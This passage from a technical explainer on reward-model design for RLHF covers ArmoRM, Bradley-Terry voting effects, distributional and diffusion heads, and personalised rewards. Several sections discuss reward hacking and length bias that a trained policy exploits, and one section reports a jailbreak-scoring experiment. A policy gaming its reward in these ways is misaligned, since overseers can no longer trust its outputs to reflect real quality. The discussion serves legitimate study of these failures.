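The 2023 paper also gives a practical reason for rating responses one at a time, which is that it takes less work than comparing every pair. Ten responses to one prompt need ten sets of ratings but form 45 pairs. The number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of pairs grows roughly with its square.

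Annotators often disagreed in the first round of HelpSteer2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.465 for helpfulness and only 0.169 for coherence. The team clarified the guidelines, dropped unreliable annotators and used up to five people per response, keeping the three who agreed most. They then removed responses whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Agreement rose to 0.791 for helpfulness and 0.428 for coherence, but part of that rise comes from discarding disagreement rather than resolving it, since about half of the annotations were removed.

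The effort seems to have helped. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and a five-row linear head scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1 after training on HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 also contains better responses, so better ratings may not explain the whole difference.

### How ArmoRM works

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, the gated model that scored below FsfairX in the 2026 comparison, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted people to be able to inspect how a reward model arrived at its score. If 60 per cent of a response's score came from its length, a developer should be able to see that and correct it.

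They first pooled eight datasets, with about 585,000 rated examples covering 19 attributes, and rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. Five of the attributes come from HelpSteer and five from UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses rated by GPT-4. Others cover safety, general quality, and the style and readability of code. UltraFeedback's truthfulness resembles HelpSteer's correctness, but they kept such pairs separate because different judges had rated them under different instructions.

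They started with an existing reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, then removed its head and froze the remaining weights. Because the remaining weights are frozen, each example needs only one pass through the network to compute its hidden state. Fitting the new head's 19 rows is then ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU.

The next step deals with length. Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would favour long responses. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score,

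r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity,

and chose λ_i so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. With the usual (Pearson) correlation, λ_i is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of verbosity. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, so that λ is 0.6. A long response with 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.26, while a short one with 0.70 and 0.30 drops to 0.52 and moves ahead. ArmoRM uses the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, but the principle is the same.

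A gate then weights the corrected scores. It takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the backbone has to compute anyway before it reaches the response, and passes it through a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units to produce 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. Safety should get a large weight for a prompt that invites dangerous answers and a small one for a maths problem. Because the weights can't be negative, the gate could not have penalised length by itself.

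No dataset contains the right weights for each prompt, so the gate learns them from comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues froze the backbone and the 19 rows, then trained the gate on about a million pairs. They applied the Bradley-Terry loss to the weighted score multiplied by a trainable factor β, which starts at 100. The scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so without β, a difference of 0.05 would give the higher-scoring response only a 0.51 probability of being preferred. Multiplying by 100 raises that probability to 0.99.

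ArmoRM therefore depends on comparisons, which shaped both the hidden states that the 19 rows take as input and the weights that combine their outputs. Ratings determined only the 19 rows themselves.

### ArmoRM against its own backbone

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Compared with the Bradley-Terry model, it gained most on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1), and lost a little on easy ones (96.9 against 99.4).

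The original preprint didn't test the model without the gate or without the verbosity correction, so these figures compare only the complete system with its starting point. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs from a collection of step-by-step maths solutions, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

Later benchmarks are less favourable. The ArmoRM paper credits its backbone to Dong and colleagues without naming the model, but Wang, He and colleagues treat it as the backbone of FsfairX. Their 2026 comparison is therefore between ArmoRM and the same network with its original one-row head.

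| Benchmark | ArmoRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| PPE Preference | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| JudgeBench | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| Average | 62.3 | 64.3 |

ArmoRM keeps a clear lead only on the successor to the benchmark its developers had reported results on. It trails by 4 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can disregard style. This is surprising because ArmoRM has a built-in correction for verbosity. The backbone was frozen, so the differences between the two models come from the layers on top and the data used to fit them.

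The ratings can't be the whole problem. The diffusion reward model in the same comparison averages 66.2 with the same frozen backbone and nearly the same ratings, but it uses a different kind of head and a plain average over the attributes. The combination of linear rows, correction and gate seems to make poor use of the data, though no published test isolates the effect of each.

### When ratings are scarce

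Attribute heads may also be weak because good ratings are expensive. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose using comparisons to make up for the shortage. They put two heads on one backbone and minimise the sum of their losses. One head is a single row trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other is a matrix trained on ratings. The comparisons and ratings can come from different responses.

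Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained an attribute head on the roughly 20,000 ratings in HelpSteer2, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral backbone. Trained alone, it scored 66.0 on RewardBench and 52.0 on RM-Bench. Training it jointly with a comparison head on 40,000 comparisons raised these scores to 79.9 and 64.4, even though they then ignored the comparison head and averaged the attribute scores. The comparisons must therefore have improved the hidden states that both heads use as input. Adding the ratings also helped the comparison head, which rose from 64.2 to 71.0 on RewardBench with a 2-billion-parameter backbone.

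Adding a gate and using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 brought the score to 90.4. This matched ArmoRM's score in the paper's table, with about a thirtieth as many ratings. In each of these tests, the joint model had more data than the model it beat. The results show that ratings and comparisons work well together, but not whether a developer should buy more ratings or more comparisons.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that if the attribute ratings broadly agree with the comparisons, a response with comparison score r has an average attribute score of at least c·r − ε, where c and ε are constants. The guarantee is limited because ε may be large, and a higher minimum doesn't imply a higher score.

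### Choosing the attributes in advance

A matrix with five rows can score only five attributes. HelpSteer leaves out humour because, according to its 2023 paper, humour and creativity help in a story but can hurt in a business letter. In Open Assistant, an older dataset with volunteer ratings, overall quality had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour. Those are averages over all prompts, however, and a developer of a storytelling product would want rows for both attributes. ArmoRM's gate can't add them, because it only redistributes weight among its 19 existing attributes.

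These datasets already include one remedy. HelpSteer's helpfulness score and UltraFeedback's overall score are ratings of the whole response, so a quality that nobody listed can still raise them. As with a scalar reward model, the score includes that quality's effect but doesn't show it separately.

Another remedy is to choose attributes for each kind of task. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) sorts prompts into five categories and gives each its own list of capabilities. Role-play has six, including empathy and conversational sense. For each capability, a small add-on to the language model learns to judge it, and another network combines the add-ons' internal vectors into one reward. Each add-on learns from comparisons on its own capability, so separating attributes doesn't require numerical ratings.

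On role-play, the base model agreed with human preferences on 56 per cent of test pairs, and the combined model on 68 per cent. The separate add-ons reached 80 to 86 per cent on their own capabilities, but those labels came from Ernie Bot, a commercial language model. Quan had also dropped every pair on which Ernie Bot changed its answer when the order was reversed, so the remaining pairs were presumably easier than the ones people judged.

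Quan also tested whether people find single attributes easier to judge. Three annotators judged each of 200 pairs of creative texts. For one group of pairs they chose the better text directly, and for the other they first scored five capabilities, such as readability and logic. They agreed much more often on the single capabilities than on the direct choice, and scoring the capabilities first also made them agree more often on the overall choice. The study is small, but it suggests that scoring attributes separately can improve the data even for a developer who only wants an overall preference.

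### Ratings that move together

Five attributes give five separate pieces of information only if their ratings vary independently, and some barely do. In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7 per cent of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation). Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this to only 73.0 per cent. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in helpfulness.

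These rows barely help predict the overall verdict, but they are more useful for finding out what it leaves out. In HelpSteer2, verbosity shares less than 1 per cent of its variance with helpfulness, so a separate row for verbosity lets a developer ask for shorter answers without giving up much helpfulness.

Language models' ratings of different attributes can be far more correlated than people's. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared ratings of summaries for coherence and for consistency with the source. The correlation between the two was 0.315 when people gave the ratings and 0.979 when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 gave all its scores in one answer, and the earlier scores biased the later ones towards similar values. Asking about each attribute in a separate prompt should prevent this particular effect. The problem could affect ArmoRM because GPT-4 rated the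 240,000 UltraFeedback examples, which are about two fifths of its data.

Length is the other common influence. NVIDIA's team argued that a model that must predict verbosity separately can learn to distinguish it from quality. That can happen only if training also changes the backbone. With a frozen backbone, the squared-error loss splits into a separate regression for each attribute, so the helpfulness row is the same with or without a verbosity row. ArmoRM's verbosity row therefore could not remove the bias from the other 18 rows, and the explicit correction was necessary.

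ArmoRM's length correction assumes that quality and length should be uncorrelated. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a different remedy for length bias without making this assumption. People often prefer a thorough explanation to a vague one, and some prompts ask for a long answer. ArmoRM's penalty coefficients λ_i are the same for every prompt, so the penalty is no smaller when a prompt asks for detail.

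A correlation can also exaggerate how much length affects a reward model's score, because longer responses tend to differ in other ways. *RATE* (2024) estimated the causal effect of length on several leading reward models, including FsfairX, and found it much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggests. It also found that a model designed to remove FsfairX's biases improved on length less than it had appeared to, and may have introduced a penalty for complexity. A correction based on correlation, like ArmoRM's, could overcorrect in the same way.

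*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this kind of side effect is general. Reward models rely on several overlapping superficial features, and correcting one shifts training pressure to the others. The paper also cites a case in which written criteria replaced a learned reward. Criteria that tested whether something was present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and responses met more of them as they grew longer. Splitting quality into separate items doesn't remove the incentive for length if most of the items reward saying more.

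### Turning the vector back into one number

Critics of reward vectors can point out that nearly every system adds the scores back together. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team trained policies on 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and gave complexity and verbosity no weight. Because the weights are fixed, this sum is equivalent to the output of a scalar head. The team chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, so the trade-off came from a benchmark and not from product users.

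Other designs change the heads but still combine their outputs into one reward. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) replaces each regression row with a classifier that sorts responses into levels of helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. A prompt can then specify a level for each attribute. For every attribute specified, the system takes the classifier's output for the requested level, subtracts the running average and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the results into one reward. This allows a developer to aim for a middle level, such as moderate detail, whereas a weighted sum would always favour either more or less detail.

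The classifiers are much less accurate when the levels are finer. Three models of 7 to 72 billion parameters chose the right level 92 to 96 per cent of the time with the coarsest set, but only 29 to 38 per cent with the finest. A near miss counts as fully wrong both in these figures and in the training loss. With squared error, by contrast, the penalty when the right level is 4 would be 1 for predicting 3 and 16 for predicting 0.

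*IntelliAsk* labels a research question 0 or 1 on whether answering it takes real effort, whether it draws on evidence in the paper, and whether it is grounded in the paper's content. With a frozen backbone, transformer heads predicted the experts' labels with an average accuracy of 72 per cent, against 65 for plain feed-forward heads. Training the backbone as well raised these figures to 73 and 67. The larger head helped by 6 or 7 points either way, unlike in Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović's tests, though with only 572 annotated questions in all, a few points correspond to a handful of questions. Adding up the labels gives the same reward, 1, to a question that only takes effort and to one that is only grounded.

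Defenders reply that separate scores are useful before they are combined. A developer can examine them and adjust their weights, and policy training can use them individually.

Scoring attributes separately helps with trade-offs a developer wants to set, but not with disagreement among the people who supplied the judgements. ArmoRM's gate learns one set of weights per prompt from everyone's pooled comparisons, so a reader who wants bluntness and one who wants tact get the same weights for the same prompt. Each attribute score is also an average, because the prediction with the lowest squared error is the mean of the ratings. A 2 for helpfulness can come from annotators who all gave 2 or from a group split evenly between 0 and 4. HelpSteer2's filter removed splits that wide before training.

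## The case for predicting a distribution, or a score for each person

Comparisons also hide such a split, because they record which response won but not who was judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the annotator's mood and, when a developer pools data collected for different purposes, the instructions the annotator was following. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons still has to rank all the responses in one order, so it settles disagreements by some rule even if nobody chose one. For the Bradley-Terry loss, that rule is a voting method called the Borda count.

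### The voting rule in the Bradley-Terry loss

Take m responses and a hidden context z that varies from one judgement to the next. In context z, response a has utility u(a, z), and the annotator picks whichever response has the higher utility. Over all contexts, a beats b with probability p(a, b), and p(a, a) counts as ½. The Borda count of a response is its average win rate:

BC(a) = (1/m) Σ_b p(a, b).

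In an election, the same rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards put the responses in the same order:

r(a) > r(b) if and only if BC(a) > BC(b).

The reason is easiest to see without regularisation. At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference to first order, which requires

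Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c), for every response a.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of responses, and a model that can give each response any score. It also allows a penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists.

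Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The win rates are as follows.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A beats each of the others head to head, yet B has the highest total and gets the highest reward. With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These rewards imply that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, but 60 per cent do. Without C in the data, A would have come first.

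Both groups rank C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse draft of the same answer. Beating C earns B a full point but A only 0.6. The winner therefore depends on which other responses the developer sampled, and language models often produce near-duplicates.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the majority claimed to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and the majority's favourite, A, would win.

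Some hidden context doesn't cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the rewards rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent random noise to every response's utility, with the same well-behaved distribution each time. Careless mistakes might roughly fit that description. A taste for bluntness does not, because people's opinions vary more for blunt answers than for bland ones.

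Real training also departs from the theorem's conditions. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, and many datasets have only two responses per prompt. With two responses, the Borda count and the majority always agree, so a reversal like the one above could arise only because the backbone generalises across prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the Borda ordering in a synthetic problem, where it held closely, but they didn't measure how often such reversals occur in real preference data. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite the Borda result as the most notable case of a training objective that applies a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

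### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

In a second example, 60 per cent of people mildly prefer A, with a utility of 6 for A and 5 for B. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer B, with a utility of 10 for B and 0 for A. B has the higher average utility, at 7.0 against 3.6, but A wins 60 per cent of comparisons, so A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Now suppose the minority's preference is also mild, with 6 for B and 5 for A. The averages become 5.6 for A and 5.4 for B, so A is now the better choice. The comparisons haven't changed, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of cases like this to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

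They illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. A minority need that information to work out how to pay for university. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less.

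Training on ratings with squared error would avoid this, because predicting the average utility minimizes the error. That works only if people's ratings measure utility on a common scale. Averaging also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to model the strength of preferences without ratings. In standard direct preference optimisation, the probability of a choice is σ(β × the difference in reward), where a fixed β sets how sharply choices respond to that difference. *MixDPO* replaces the fixed β with a distribution learned from the data and averages the probability over it. Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. On PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 annotators chosen to capture diverse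 values, the method also widened the average margin between preferred and rejected responses across demographic groups.

However, the model uses a single distribution of β for the whole dataset, so it can't detect that the 40 per cent in the example care more than the 60 per cent. The impossibility result also still applies, because both versions of the example produce the same data.

### A mean and a variance

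A reward model trained on pooled data produces a large gap between two responses' scores when people unanimously prefer one, and a gap near zero when they are evenly split. Gârbacea (2026) therefore overstates the problem in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* by arguing that such a model can't distinguish the two cases. But a gap near zero can also mean that nobody cares which response they get, and a scalar head's scores don't show whether people are indifferent or bitterly divided.

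Siththaranjan and colleagues propose heads that can. Their mean-and-variance head has two rows of weights. The first gives a mean μ, and the second gives a number f that becomes a standard deviation, σ = log(1 + exp(f)), which is always positive. (In this section's formulas for this head, σ is a standard deviation and not the logistic function.) The model treats a response's utility as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If annotators chose a over b, the loss is

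−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Comparisons contain information about σ because a divisive response loses to some weak responses and beats some strong ones. Its win rate therefore changes slowly with the quality of the response it is compared against, and a larger σ fits that pattern. Siththaranjan and colleagues also built a categorical head, whose ten outputs are the probabilities of ten evenly spaced utilities between 0 and 1.

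With either head, a cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose a helpful but dangerous answer has a mean score of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the model, the dangerous answer has a 74 per cent chance of being preferred. But its 1st percentile is 2.0 − 2.33 × 1.5 = −1.5, while the refusal's is 0.3, so ranking by the 1st percentile puts the refusal first.

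Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They trained versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They pooled the two kinds of pairs without indicating which criterion applied. They then used the models to score one safe and one harmful response in each of 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher.

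| Head | Ranking by | Jailbreak rate (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Score | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Mean and variance | Mean | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean and variance | 1st percentile | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical | 1st percentile | 13.4 | 66.2 |

Predicting a distribution helped only with the cautious ranking. Both new heads did worse than the scalar head when ranked by their means. The cautious ranking cut the number of failures from 47 to 38 with one head and to 25 with the other, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about 2 points. A scalar model trained only on the harmlessness judgements had a jailbreak rate of 3.7 per cent, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

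The hidden context in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original dataset, the prompts in the two halves differed so much that a reward model could infer the criterion from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They acknowledge that a developer who knows the criterion for each pair could train two separate heads. They suggest that their method is most useful when nobody recorded the context, for example when annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

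The predicted distributions can also reveal hidden context in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in utility comes from differences between responses, rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the mean-and-variance head, this share was 0.89 with the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 with the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 with both.

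The spread that the head predicts need not match the spread of people's opinions, because the loss treats the two utilities as independent draws even though the same person judges both responses. Suppose two blunt answers differ only by a typo, and half of readers love bluntness while half hate it, but everyone prefers the answer without the typo. If the head predicted a wide spread for both answers, the formula would give each a roughly 50% chance of being preferred, so training reduces the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method estimates the distribution accurately.

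### Quantiles

A normal distribution has a single peak. If six people rate a response 4 and four rate it 0, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at the mean of 2.4, a rating nobody gave. A quantile head can show the split. It has one output for each of several percentiles, and for this response its 20th percentile should be 0 and its 80th should be 4.

Quantile regression trains an output q for level τ on a rating y with the loss

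τ (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.9, the penalty for predicting one point too low is nine times the penalty for predicting one point too high, so q settles where about 90 per cent of the ratings lie below it. Nicolai Dorka applied this approach to reward models in QRM (2024). Wang and colleagues, who developed the diffusion reward model of September 2026, object that QRM's estimates are unstable at the extremes and that its quantiles can cross, so that the predicted 60th percentile is lower than the 50th.

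### The diffusion head

Wang and colleagues' alternative assumes no particular shape for the distribution. It uses a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, that learns to turn random noise into realistic vectors of ratings.

The backbone is the same as ArmoRM's: the frozen FsfairX network, with 7.5 billion parameters and no scalar head. On top sits a small transformer with three blocks and about 12 million parameters. In training, the system takes a rating vector r_0 and mixes it with random noise ε:

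r_t = √ᾱ_t · r_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

As t goes from 1 to 1,000, ᾱ_t shrinks from near 1 to near 0, so later steps contain more noise. The head receives r_t, t and the response's hidden state, and learns to predict the noise ε by minimizing squared error over the attributes that someone rated. For example, if ᾱ_t is 0.64, a rating of 0.5 with noise of 1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. A head that predicts the noise correctly can recover the rating as (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5.

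To score a new response, the head starts from pure noise and, over ten steps, removes the noise it predicts. If similar responses got ratings near 0 or near 1, some starting points lead to a score near 0 and others to a score near 1. The system runs this process 32 times and averages all the scores in the resulting 32 vectors, each with 19 attribute scores, into one reward. This takes 1.63 times as long as scoring with FsfairX.

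Wang and colleagues trained the head on ArmoRM's collection of ratings. They trained another version on 273,000 comparisons, using made-up ratings of 0.5 and −0.5 and adding a Bradley-Terry loss. The version trained on ArmoRM's ratings averaged 66.2 across their benchmarks, and the version trained on comparisons averaged 65.8. ArmoRM averaged 62.3, and the 8-billion-parameter version of QRM averaged 64.1.

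They say this comparison uses matched data and backbones and so isolates the effect of the head. This is doubtful for QRM, because the name of the model they tested, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2, suggests a Llama 3.1 backbone, while FsfairX is based on Llama 3. ArmoRM also has a gate and a length correction, so it differs in more than the type of head.

The diffusion head's lead over ArmoRM is also uneven. Summed over the six results in the average, it is 23.3 points, of which 13.4 come from RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench 2 (66.5 to 65.6), although Wang and colleagues used that benchmark to tune the diffusion head. The average lead over FsfairX with its original scalar head is 1.9 points, and two thirds of it comes from RMB. The scalar head scores higher on RM-Bench (71.7 to 68.8).

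Wang and colleagues write that their model outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench. Their breakdown by subject supports this, with their model at 58.6, GPT-4o at 54.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 54.6. But their main results table contradicts it, with GPT-4o at 59.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 64.8.

URM, a model that predicts a mean and a variance, averages 66.1, almost the same as the diffusion head. The two models use different backbones and data, so the comparison doesn't show which head is better, but it gives little reason to think that high benchmark scores require a flexible distribution.

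Another doubt is that the head's best results depend on sampling settings that distort the distribution it learned. The head uses a technique called guidance, which multiplies the influence of the response's text on the predicted noise by 7. With a factor of 1, which corresponds to the learned distribution, its score on RewardBench 2 drops from 65.6 to 57.6. Taking 50 sampling steps instead of 10 should normally follow the learned distribution more closely, but it lowers the score to 51.3.

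### Does the predicted spread match human disagreement?

Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion head's samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, including cases where the annotators disagreed. One of their measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of points ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, it was 0.80 for the diffusion head and 1.03 for a baseline that gives every response the same overall distribution of ratings. The diffusion head also did better than the baseline on the other two measures.

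The results for correctness were mixed. The diffusion head had the lowest Wasserstein distance (0.85 against 1.02 for the fixed distribution), but the fixed distribution was slightly closer on the other two measures, even though it ignores the response and should be easy to beat. The test also didn't include a mean-and-variance or quantile head, so it can't show that diffusion represents disagreement better than simpler designs.

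The head does detect some disagreement. Its helpfulness samples formed separate groups for 63.2 per cent of the responses that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6 per cent of those whose ratings differed by at most one point. One reason for the false alarms may be the training data, about two fifths of which are GPT-4's ratings. When the hidden state doesn't contain enough information to predict such ratings, the head can learn a wide spread even if people would agree about the response.

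The spread helps identify unreliable decisions. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 30 per cent of cases in which the two leading responses' samples overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose by 2.8 points on PPE Correctness and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB. They didn't test whether the gap between two scalar rewards would identify those cases equally well. When the system had to choose in every case, ranking responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test.

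Wang and colleagues also used the rewards to train a policy with PPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the starting model scored 59.4. Training raised this to 71.5 with ArmoRM, 73.6 with FsfairX and 74.8 with the diffusion head. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, the trained policies scored 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0, in the same order. The differences between FsfairX and the diffusion head are small, and the paper reports only one figure for each policy and test. The policy received only the average over all samples and attributes, so these gains can't come from using information about disagreement during training.

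### A weight vector for each person

A distribution can show that some people dislike a response, but not which people. If the data record who made each judgement, a reward model can learn a score for each person. Training a separate head with 4,096 weights for each person would require far more comparisons than most people would be willing to make.

Low-rank reward modelling, or LoRe, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by sharing a few heads among everyone. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, explains the method and builds on it. The model has K reward heads, v_1 to v_K, on one backbone, and person n has K weights. That person's reward is

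R_n(x, y) = w_n1 v_1(x, y) + … + w_nK v_K(x, y).

This resembles ArmoRM's weighted sum, except that the weights depend on the person instead of the prompt, and nobody decides in advance what the heads should measure. People with different weights can therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders, as in the example of the chemists' tool and the children's homework helper.

Training fits the heads and everyone's weights together with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each comparison with the weights of the person who made it. For a new person, the heads stay fixed and only that person's K weights are fitted, which is an ordinary logistic regression. With linear heads, giving 1,000 people separate heads would take about 4.1 million weights, while five shared heads and five weights per person take 25,480. The method is called low-rank because a matrix with one row for each person's combined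 head has a rank of at most K.

These methods can fit a new person's weights from little data, which is their main practical result. Freedman cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough. This agrees with the bound by Zhu and colleagues, in which the error grows with the number of weights fitted. Freedman also proposes collecting a few new comparisons from time to time and refitting the weights, so that the system can follow changes in people's values without retraining the heads.

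She demonstrated the procedure on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values she set as weights on six moral concerns, such as care and authority. The demonstration shows that the procedure runs, but not that a few heads can capture real people's preferences. She also dropped LoRe's requirement that weights can't be negative, so something one person likes can count against a response for someone else.

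LoRe needs data that many collections lack. Imai and colleagues note that HH-RLHF has no demographic or group labels, whereas PRISM includes profiles of its annotators. A new user has no weights until they make comparisons, so the system has to start from a default such as the average. Ten comparisons can only find the best fit among the preferences the shared heads can express, and someone whose tastes lie outside that range will get a poor reward function however many comparisons they make. Even a perfect personal score leaves out other context, since the same user may want a long explanation one day and a quick answer another.

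### Personal or shared preferences

Gârbacea argues that developers should train language models on individual preferences, because the average user represented by a pooled reward model may not exist. If 60 per cent of people want direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, a model trained on everyone's judgements will favour direct answers. The problem grows with the number of qualities that matter. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three independent qualities, only 22 per cent (0.6³) are in the majority on all three.

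She also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. Those gains show that personal data can be useful, but not that nobody is worse off. For someone with typical tastes, weights fitted to a few of their own comparisons could easily be less accurate than weights averaged over thousands of people.

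A personal reward function can also learn to reward a person's mistakes. If a user consistently prefers answers that confirm a false belief, the Bradley-Terry loss treats this like any other preference. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could create filter bubbles and make manipulation easier. She proposes personalising only within safety limits that apply to everyone. But people disagree about those limits too, so someone still has to combine their preferences into a common rule.

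Freedman starts from decisions that affect many people at once, such as moderating an online community or allocating donated organs, where it is impossible to give each person a separate answer. She therefore uses the personal reward models as a jury. Each model ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule chosen by the developer determines the winner. People can then inspect and debate the rule, which they can't easily do when the rule is a side effect of the loss.

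In the earlier example with A, B and C, the choice of rule changes the result. A wins if the jury picks the response with the most first places. It also wins under Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head victories, and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. B wins only under the Borda count. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-duplicate such as C doesn't change the result. But all of these rules use only rankings, so none would give the students who need the Pell Grant more influence than those who are mildly bored by it.

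Freedman suggests that a jury may also resist reward hacking, because a policy would have to satisfy many reward models at once. But the jurors all use the same backbone and the same K heads, so they are less independent than this implies, and a response that exploits an error in the shared hidden state could win votes from all of them.

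## The case for comparing two responses directly

In the example with A, B and C, voting rules disagree about the winner, but A beats each of its rivals head to head. With a third group of annotators, there may be no response that beats every other. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

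No scores can reproduce these three majorities. The first two require r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), so r(A) > r(C), but the third requires r(C) > r(A).

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives such cycles as an example of what the Bradley-Terry model can't capture. Here the three responses have equal Borda counts, so the loss gives them equal rewards and the model predicts an even split on every pair. A pairwise preference model avoids this by taking two responses as input and predicting which one people prefer, without scoring each separately.

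### How cycles arise

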